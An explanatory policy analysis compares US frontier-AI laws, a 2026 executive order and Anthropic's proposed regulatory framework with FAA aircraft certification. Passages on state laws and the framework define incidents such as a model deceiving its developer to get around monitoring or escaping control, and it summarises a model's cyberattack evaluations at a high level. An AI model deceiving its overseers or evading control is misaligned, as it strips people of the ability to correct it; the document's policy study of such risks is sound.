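# The AI regulation plans of Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, June and July 2026

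## US rules for the most powerful AI models up to early June 2026

In the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies each published a plan for regulating the most powerful AI models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude, published his on 10 June. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed on 1 July, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, on 14 July. All three want someone outside the company to test these models for dangerous abilities, and they want the United States to lead. They disagree about whether the US government should be able to stop a company from releasing a model. When Amodei published his plan, no American law written for AI gave any government that power. Eight days earlier, the president had signed an order in which he expressly declined to create it.

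### Frontier models and where the law draws the line

A frontier model is one of the few most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. "Most capable" is too loose for a statute, and American legislators have mostly relied on a compute threshold, under which a law covers a model if its training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets the number at 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion), according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning.

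Developers can estimate that figure before they start training, so they know early whether the law applies to them. But the figure is only an indirect measure of danger. A developer who finds a more efficient way to train can build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold, and a model above the threshold may not be dangerous. California's legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition.

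The alternative is a capability threshold, which covers any model that scores above a set level on chosen tests, regardless of how much computing power its training used. This is closer to what people worry about, but nobody knows whether the rule covers a model until someone has tested it. The result can depend on which tests they chose, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and which version they tested.

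Cybersecurity offers the plainest example of such a test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of data (the flag) in a computer system with a known weakness, and the model must find and exploit the weakness to retrieve it. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran such exercises on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from the public. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Institute also built a simulated corporate network and set the model a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps; the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

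The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the Institute would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The test could also have understated the model's ability, because its results were still improving when it reached the Institute's limit on how much text it could process per attempt. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also cleared the Institute's other simulation, where the earlier version had got stuck. Anthropic's partners had the later version, so for a while the best public government test described a weaker model than the one in use, which is a problem for any law that bases a duty on a test score.

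### Three state laws built on disclosure

By the end of May 2026, three state legislatures had passed legislation aimed at frontier developers, the companies that build frontier models, but only California's was in force. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would narrow it. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended version aligns with California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists SB 315 as enrolled on 29 May, the last step before a bill goes to the governor. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, so it was not yet law when Amodei wrote.

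The three texts share most of their definitions nearly word for word. Each uses the 10^26 threshold and puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

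A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what level of capability it treats as dangerous and what it does when a model reaches that level. With each new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and discloses how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally, by default every three months. Finally, it must report "critical safety incidents". These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk.

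| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early June 2026 | In force | Signed; effective 1 January 2027 | Passed; awaiting signature |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Annual, from 1 January 2028 |
| Company must file a statement before operating | No | Yes | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |

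Under these rules, no official decides whether a model can be released. In California, a developer can publish its transparency report on the day of release without anyone's approval. It also writes its own safety framework and sets its own danger levels. If it breaks its own rules, the state attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. New York raises the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations. These penalties may embarrass a company more than they deter it, though a public finding that it had ignored its own safety framework would harm it in other ways.

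New York and Illinois come closest to making developers pass a check before they release a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and Illinois copied the idea. But the New York statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, so a developer could complete it truthfully however dangerous its model is.

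The Illinois audit goes further than anything in the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor examines the company's compliance and internal controls but is not required to test a model. A company that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass.

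States had considered stricter rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that California's earlier bill, SB 1047, contained a "kill switch" provision on shutting models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, and the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all leave the provision out. Drafts of both RAISE and SB 53 required third-party evaluation, but the final versions did not. The resulting state laws were close to what the leading companies already did voluntarily, which is probably why they passed.

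### Federal testing by agreement

The federal government's closest thing to an AI inspector is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. It works by agreement with the companies. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI entered agreements on 5 May 2026.

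NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are useful because a released model will usually refuse to help with an attack, and a refusal reveals little about what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where government specialists can use material they could never show a company.

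By May 2026, five leading developers had agreed to let the government examine their models before release. CAISI could tell a company what it had found, but the agreements gave it no authority to order changes or delay a launch. No statute required developers to sign an agreement.

### The dispute over preemption

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In 2025 the House passed a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The moratorium would have preempted state rules without replacing them with federal ones. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

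On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). According to CSIS, the order also set up a litigation task force and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration still needed a court or Congress to override one. In March 2026 it sent Congress recommendations for a light national framework that would preempt state laws.

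Supporters of preemption argue that complying with fifty sets of rules is costly for companies that sell the same product in every state. For frontier models, this problem was still small in June 2026. A company that meets New York's 72-hour reporting deadline will ordinarily meet California's 15-day one too, and the Illinois audit was the only major new burden. Levi and colleagues nonetheless call the result an emerging patchwork. Their worry is fairer as a forecast, since states have introduced hundreds of AI bills of all kinds in the past few years. CSIS instead sees the states as test beds where the most burdensome proposals failed and the moderate ones became law, and it thinks Congress should learn from them.

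Under their state laws, California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of compliance with their own rules. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for more of its law, but only if the substitute also requires independent audits. In June 2026 there was no federal law on frontier AI models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Much of this argument concerned expected future models until April 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company's Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg,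 a widely used video program, on a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the effort. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company was most worried by the model's ability to turn a flaw into a working attack and then combine several such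 attacks into a complete break-in.

Some critics dismissed the company's claims about the power of Mythos Preview as hype. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure the ability to exploit flaws, and the evidence on finding them was weaker. Serious recorded vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 262% above the 2025 baseline in May, but the partners were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that wide release would probably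 force defenders to patch software much faster or suffer more successful attacks.

Even on the more cautious reading, the episode exposed a gap in the rules. Anthropic alone had decided whether to release the model and which companies would get it first. Another developer with a similar model could have chosen differently, and a transparency report published on launch day would have satisfied California's disclosure rule for new models. The episode also drew the White House's attention. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, speaking of a possible order under which future models with major security implications would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". This was a considerable change for an administration that had spent a year removing AI rules.

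### The executive order of 2 June

The order that followed was much milder than Hassett's remark. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR calls the final order a scaled-back version of that draft. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, says the same of the postponed text. Their account is safer because the leaked draft can be compared with the final order, so the delay seems to have changed little.

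Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June, though some accounts give the date as 1 June. The White House's text (2026) has 2 June in the signature block, as does the version printed on 5 June in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal.

Most of the order concerns the defence of government and critical computer systems. Section 3 deals with frontier models and uses a capability threshold. Within 60 days, by 1 August, agencies were to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would determine which models counted as "covered frontier models". Biological weapons and loss of control, which the state laws address, play no part in that designation.

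The same agencies were to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company could ask the government whether a model in development met the threshold. If it did, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and the company and the government would together choose which partners got early access. The 30 days were thus counted back from the first limited release, the stage Mythos Preview reached on 7 April, and public release could come later. In effect, the order added the government to the arrangement Anthropic had improvised, if the company agreed.

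Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use the section as authority for a licensing system, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the government keeps its powers under other statutes. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the administration used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models.

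## 10 June: Amodei's plan for a government power to block unsafe models

Eight days after Trump signed his order, Amodei asked Congress to give the government the power to block unsafe models, which the order had stopped short of creating. On 10 June he published an essay on his personal website, and Anthropic released a 19-page companion, the Advanced AI Framework. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the proposals as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) summed them up as a call for the government to block dangerous models the way it grounds unsafe aircraft. That summary is fair to the essay, but the framework, which legislators would have to work from, is looser.

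### Why disclosure was no longer enough

Amodei begins *Policy on the AI Exponential* by arguing that AI is advancing faster than Congress can pass laws. In four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at large AI companies, and Congress can take that long to pass one law. If progress continues for another year or two, he expects AI to become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A law written for today's models could therefore take effect when those models are long out of date.

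Amodei thinks detailed legislation would have been a mistake in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic already suspected that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form these risks would take, how to test for them or which precautions would work. Legislators would have had to guess. He gives Anthropic's voluntary safety policy as an example. When the company commits to a fixed list of requirements, he writes, the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the compliance work (surely an impression, not a measurement), while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. Such mistakes are harder to correct in a statute than in a company's own policy.

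Anthropic therefore backed disclosure. Developers would publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Legislators would later use that evidence to write narrow rules against the risks that had proved real. The company supported the state laws in California, New York and Illinois on this basis. As late as December 2025, it was proposing a federal standard of the same kind, built on published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and system cards (the reports on testing that developers issue with new models).

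Amodei's main evidence that the time for narrow rules has come is Claude Mythos Preview. He takes its success at finding software flaws as proof that AI models are now tools of national strategic importance. He believes biological risks may soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting autonomously may not be far behind. The evidence for the cybersecurity danger is much better than for the other two. Mythos Preview gave legislators a concrete example in cybersecurity, but it did not show what a dangerous loss of control would look like or how to test for one, and by Amodei's own reasoning about 2024, not knowing this was a reason to wait. He would presumably answer that waiting has become riskier, since he already thinks the government's first steps are at least a year behind the technology, but Congress was just as slow in 2024.

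Amodei's precedent is the regulation of cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy depends on but which can kill large numbers of people if someone designs or operates them badly. He picks the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the agency to copy. He argues that frontier models should have to undergo technical testing and auditing, and that the government should block or reverse their release if they fall short of high safety standards.

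Amodei says that the most powerful systems may, "perhaps relatively soon", look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. In a footnote he gives the example of severe biological risks, which may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be far worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes in its survey of other industries that even good aviation regulation leaves some crashes. A regulator can investigate a crash and correct the rule that failed, but nobody would want to regulate a possible pandemic weapon by learning from accidents. Amodei says that stronger measures may be necessary if systems become that dangerous, but he does not specify them. He thinks that designing them now would repeat the error of legislating too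 early.

### What developers would have to do

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) sets out the rules, which would cover a company that trains models using more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that still has little revenue. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense, because the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

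The most common suspicion about the plan is that Anthropic wants rules that its competitors cannot afford. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue that mandatory testing would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers, while Anthropic has already absorbed much of the cost through its own safety policy. They were writing about the essay, which mentions only a compute threshold. The framework's financial tests would exempt a university or a small start-up. Their argument is stronger for companies large enough to be covered, because the framework resembles what Anthropic already does and would probably cost it less than it would cost some of its rivals. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may value a reputation for safety.

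Four kinds of risk come under the rules:

- biological weapons;
- offensive cyber operations;
- loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its developer's or user's intentions in ways they cannot readily stop;
- automated research and development, meaning AI systems that do the work of building better AI, where this could speed up or worsen the other three.

Unlike the state laws, the list includes automated research but leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is much wider than the June executive order's list, which was limited to cyber ability.

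Each developer would publish a safety framework that explains how it evaluates the four risks and names the executive responsible. Every year it would certify to the agency that it had followed its framework, and it would face civil penalties if it misrepresented its compliance. It would also publish a system card whenever it released to the general public a model that was "materially more capable" than its earlier ones in any of the four areas or had materially weaker safeguards.

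The company would also publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would cover all its models together, including any internal-only model substantially riskier than those it sold, and estimate the danger remaining in each area after safeguards. Anthropic says a member of the public should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion as someone with all the company's information.

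A developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. As in the state laws, such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. They also include the theft of a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work), harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, so Anthropic's proposal was less strict than their laws on this point. Developers would also have to protect their weights against thieves and disloyal employees, hire people to try to break in, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness this revealed.

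The second half of the framework covers defences that would help no matter which company or country a dangerous model came from. It recommends that companies selling made-to-order DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, that governments stockpile reusable respirators, and that operators of critical infrastructure install software fixes faster. Anthropic admits that it has far fewer such ideas for loss of control and automated research.

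### Independent evaluators and the problem of shopping for them

Anthropic writes that "self-assessment is not enough". Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to begin regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards and get access to the developer's most capable models, and the developer would have to answer its questions within reason. It would then publish a review stating whether the evidence supports the risk report, whether the redactions are justified and whether it disagrees about the level of risk. It would have to keep trade secrets and national security information confidential, but the developer could not otherwise restrict what it wrote, including complaints about how the developer had treated it. The evaluator would examine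 the models as well as the paperwork, which the auditor in Illinois does not have to do.

The evaluator could be a government agency or a private organisation. Amodei calls the private version a "regulatory markets" approach, in which the government authorises and inspects private evaluators, and developers choose among them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) had already proposed licensed private regulators for AI. The approach is attractive because private evaluators can hire quickly and pay well, and the government only has to supervise them instead of examining every model.

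Aviation safety also began with private inspectors. Negroni writes in *A Lesson For Boeing & the FAA* that the private testing organisation UL employed 33 inspectors to examine aircraft between 1921 and 1925. The industry then pressed the federal government to take over, because flights would soon cross borders and need public infrastructure, and people did not want a third party in charge of flying. Anthropic similarly writes that a government agency would ideally evaluate AI models itself and might eventually replace the private evaluators.

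Developers would choose their own evaluators, which is an obvious weakness. Anthropic calls this problem "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks whichever evaluator asks the least and judges most generously, and evaluators learn that strictness loses them customers. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Evaluators could also be paid from a common industry fund, and their staff could be barred for a time from taking jobs at the companies they had reviewed. Random assignment would do the most to prevent shopping because it takes the choice away from developers, but Anthropic offers it only as something agencies "could" do. The plan firmly requires only that developers engage a qualified, independent evaluator, and random assignment will make little difference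 until several such organisations exist.

### What the agency could do about a dangerous model

Some enforcement provisions would apply in every version of the plan. The law would forbid intentionally false or misleading statements about safety, protect employees who report problems, and let the agency seek penalties from a developer that skipped an evaluation or failed to report an incident. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, though Anthropic gives no percentages. Even a small percentage of that revenue would far exceed California's maximum penalty of $1 million.

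The power to stop a model comes under a separate heading, as a set of "possible approaches". In the approach that Anthropic describes, an agency would read the system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reviews, and could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required documents or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
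3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

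Anthropic adds several possible limits on the agency, which legislators could combine. The agency might have to sue and persuade a court instead of imposing a remedy itself. If a catastrophe was imminent, it could get a temporary order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. It could act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of how dangerous a model was. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could ask for a fast judicial review.

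Anthropic had particular reason to want these protections. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had responded by putting it on a national security blacklist. Anthropic was now asking the same government for a regulator, which probably explains why the framework forbids the agency to favour or punish a developer on grounds unrelated to its models.

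The ban on the agency acting on its own judgement is harder to defend. Suppose the evaluator missed that a model could help design a pathogen, but government specialists found this using classified material. Unless the government was serving as the evaluator, the agency would have no violation to cite. It might argue that the evaluator was unqualified, but that would be an awkward way to warn about the danger.

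### State laws would stay until Congress matched the plan

Anthropic opposed the administration's push for a light federal standard that would displace the states' rules. It argued that Congress should leave state laws in place until it passes federal rules at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, federal law should displace only state rules on the specific functions Congress has taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. Courts should resolve doubtful cases in favour of the states, and obeying the federal rules should not give a company immunity from lawsuits. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls this "surgical" preemption in its summary and gives child safety and consumer protection as subjects the states would keep.

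Anthropic's condition for preemption uses the framework itself as the benchmark, so a federal law with a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents could satisfy it and replace the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. An advantage of the condition is that it gives developers who want a single national rule a reason to support a strict one. If Congress started with a mild version of the plan, as Anthropic allows, the law would fall short of the strongest measures and the states could keep legislating. It was unclear whether Washington would accept these terms. Rozen observes that Anthropic would need Trump's support, and the president had asked Congress for preemption without any such conditions.

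### How the FAA approves an aircraft

The FAA approves a design before any airline can fly it. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the agency and applies. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the rules the design must meet, and adds special conditions for features that existing rules do not cover. Next the manufacturer plans how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA decides whether the method is sound. The agency also audits the factory.

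The manufacturer then supplies engineering data and runs extensive ground and flight tests, while the FAA inspects the prototypes and oversees the official flights. If the design meets every requirement, the FAA approves it with a type certificate, then issues a production certificate, which allows the manufacturer to build it in quantity. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery.

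Amodei wants to borrow aviation's principle that a product must pass a test and that the government can block it, but he is very unlikely to want the FAA's timetable. According to the FAA, certifying a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years, and certifying a modified version of an existing one usually takes three to five. Amodei describes AI progressing in four years from writing barely coherent code to writing most of the code at the leading companies. Elsewhere in the essay, he complains that drug regulators take seven or eight years over a new treatment and will be overwhelmed when AI produces more of them.

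The FAA delegates most of the checking. Federal law lets it use qualified people and organisations, including the manufacturer's own employees. Under the current system, called Organization Designation Authorization, a unit inside the company carries out checks on the agency's behalf. The usual justification, according to Claims Journal (2019), is that the FAA cannot have as much expertise as a company like Boeing, so it leaves routine decisions to company engineers and saves its own expertise for the most complex and dangerous questions. The FAA rejects the term "self-certification" and points out that some form of delegation goes back to the 1920s. According to a 2013 government report cited in Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*, people outside the FAA performed more than 90% of certification tasks.

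### What the Boeing 737 MAX showed about delegation

When Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing had to choose between designing a new aircraft and modifying the 737, which first flew passengers in the 1960s. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which compares past engineering disasters with current AI practice, points out that modifying the 737 was quicker and cheaper, and that certifying the result as a variant of an existing aircraft would spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. The modified aircraft, the 737 MAX, had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down on its own. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after MCAS responded to faulty sensor data by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people.

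According to Claims Journal, the FAA reviewed MCAS early in development and Boeing's delegated unit later approved it. The FAA says its experts also tested the system in flight. But according to Brookings, a task force commissioned by the FAA found that Boeing employees had done virtually all the analysis of MCAS, and that two FAA employees who were relatively unfamiliar with the system had reviewed their work. In 2021 the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, concluded that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's delegated unit did not give its staff enough independence.

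*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is harsher. It blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and attributes this to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Investigators found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own engineers when they raised concerns. Boeing and the FAA later suggested that the certification had followed the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the rules were defective. A company can likewise comply with the state disclosure laws for AI and still release an unsafe model.

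A change made before the crashes is relevant to Anthropic's plan, which has to deal with the same problem. Until 2004, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* explains, the FAA appointed individual engineers inside each manufacturer. The company paid them, but they reported directly to the FAA. Later, the engineers worked in units run by the companies, so they answered to the company that paid them. The paper treats this change as a cause of the disaster, since Boeing managers discouraged staff who had spotted problems with the software.

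On this point the framework is clearly better than the system that approved MCAS. Its evaluators would work outside the developer and publish their disagreements, which the developer could not edit. *Frontier AI Auditing* also concludes from the crashes that AI auditors must be genuinely independent third parties, and it backs private auditors under public oversight.

An independent evaluator does not make up for a weak agency, however. According to Brookings, delegation tends to fail when the company gains by keeping the regulator uninformed, the technology is too complicated for the regulator's staff, the agency has too few people, or the company has political influence. Frontier AI could easily meet all of these conditions. Some analysts expected aircraft makers to stay honest because an unsafe plane would soon crash and investigators would find out why. Frontier AI may also lack this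 safeguard, since investigators of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used.

After the second crash, the FAA took full control of airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, which it could do because the authority had always been its own. In 2020 Congress made it unlawful for companies to put undue pressure on employees who do the FAA's work. It also repealed provisions from 2018 that had pushed the agency to delegate as fully as possible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Broderick, in *How The Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Derailed A Century Of Delegation*, reports that approvals of new products now take longer than ever, partly because of the 2020 law.

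On 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue the airworthiness certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. Since September, the FAA and Boeing had done the checks in alternate weeks and reached similar findings. This is a sensible way to restore trust in a delegate, and an AI agency could copy it by repeating some of the evaluators' work. However, under the strictest version of Anthropic's limits, the AI agency could not act on what it found.

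### Why "an FAA for AI" describes the essay better than the framework

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* likens Anthropic's proposal to the FAA's system, with compulsory tests and government power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. The two documents look rather different from each other when each is compared step by step with what the FAA does.

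| | FAA certification | Amodei's essay | Advanced AI Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed before release | A certificate | Testing and auditing to high standards | A system card, if the model is materially more capable or less well guarded |
| Who sets the standard | The FAA, for each design | Left open | Largely the developer, in its safety framework |
| Who tests | Manufacturer, its delegated staff and the FAA | A qualified third party | The developer, then an independent evaluator |
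| If the regulator does nothing | The aircraft stays on the ground | Left open | The developer can release the model |
| Who can stop it | The FAA | The government | The agency or a court, depending on the options chosen |

The fourth row matters most. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design is safe before anyone can fly passengers in it. Under the framework, a developer can release a model unless the agency finds a violation, which it may have to prove in court. *Certified Safe* (2024) sketches an approval system for AI that requires one authorisation before training and another before deployment, each attached to strict safety and security measures, but Anthropic proposes neither authorisation.

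A second difference is the timing of evaluation. The evaluator reviews the developer's most recent risk report, which is written every six months. Suppose a company publishes a report in January, the evaluator reviews it in February, and the company releases a much more capable model in March. The company must publish a system card with its own test results in March, but its next risk report is not due until July, and the outside review comes after that. The public could be using the model for at least four months before any outsider assessed it. A diligent evaluator might see the model earlier, because it has access to the developer's most capable ones, but the framework does not require the developer to wait for its opinion before release. In this respect the plan is weaker than the voluntary agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, under which the government was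 already examining models before release.

The word "materially" creates another loophole. An AI developer would have an incentive to describe a new model as a modest improvement, since it would then owe no system card, and it would be the first to judge whether the improvement was modest. Boeing had a similar incentive with the 737 MAX. It gained a good deal by having the aircraft treated as a variant, and the inspector general later criticised the FAA's guidance on fitting new technology into existing aircraft.

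The fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", and the ban applies to "further" models. Read literally, this wording allows the agency to punish a developer for a dangerous model that is already out and to hold back its next one, but not to stop a dangerous model before its first release, unless the developer had already committed some other violation. Acting after release may be enough for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off, but it would not be enough for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot take back the copies. The essay's demand that releases be "blocked or reversed" covers both kinds of model only if the government can act before release.

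Anthropic's usual phrase is "block or deter", and most of its framework relies on deterrence. Anthropic writes that policymakers could begin with a "lighter-touch model" and revisit the choice as models improve and evaluators gain experience, but it doesn't say what the lighter version would leave out. A Congress that enacted only disclosure, outside reviews and fines could fairly claim to be following the framework. Anthropic has decent reasons to be cautious, since it concedes that there is no mature supply of independent evaluators, and giving a strict blocking power to people who cannot yet tell a safe model from a dangerous one would cause arbitrary delays. But these reasons apply just as much to Amodei's essay, in which he asks for binding rules now.

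Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that the plan does too little. He says that rules on deployment do not address catastrophic risk and that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide. His objection is stronger for some dangers than for others. A model that helps people build weapons does most of its harm once many people can use it, so control over release is a reasonable defence. But loss of control and automated research could begin inside the company, before any release. The framework partly addresses this by including risky internal models in the six-monthly reports. Perhaps the agency could also restrict their use, since Anthropic speaks of "internal deployment", but it could not stop a company from training a more powerful model. Amodei seems to be leaving that sort of measure until AI resembles nuclear material, and he gives no test for when it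 does.

### A coalition of democracies

Beyond safety testing, the essay proposes wage insurance and possibly a universal basic income for workers who lose out to AI. To protect civil liberties, it proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and ending the government's bulk purchases of Americans' data. The last part, on other countries, argues that democracies must lead in AI. Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and compares a country three years behind to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make a dictatorship permanent by replacing soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order and by watching every citizen at once.

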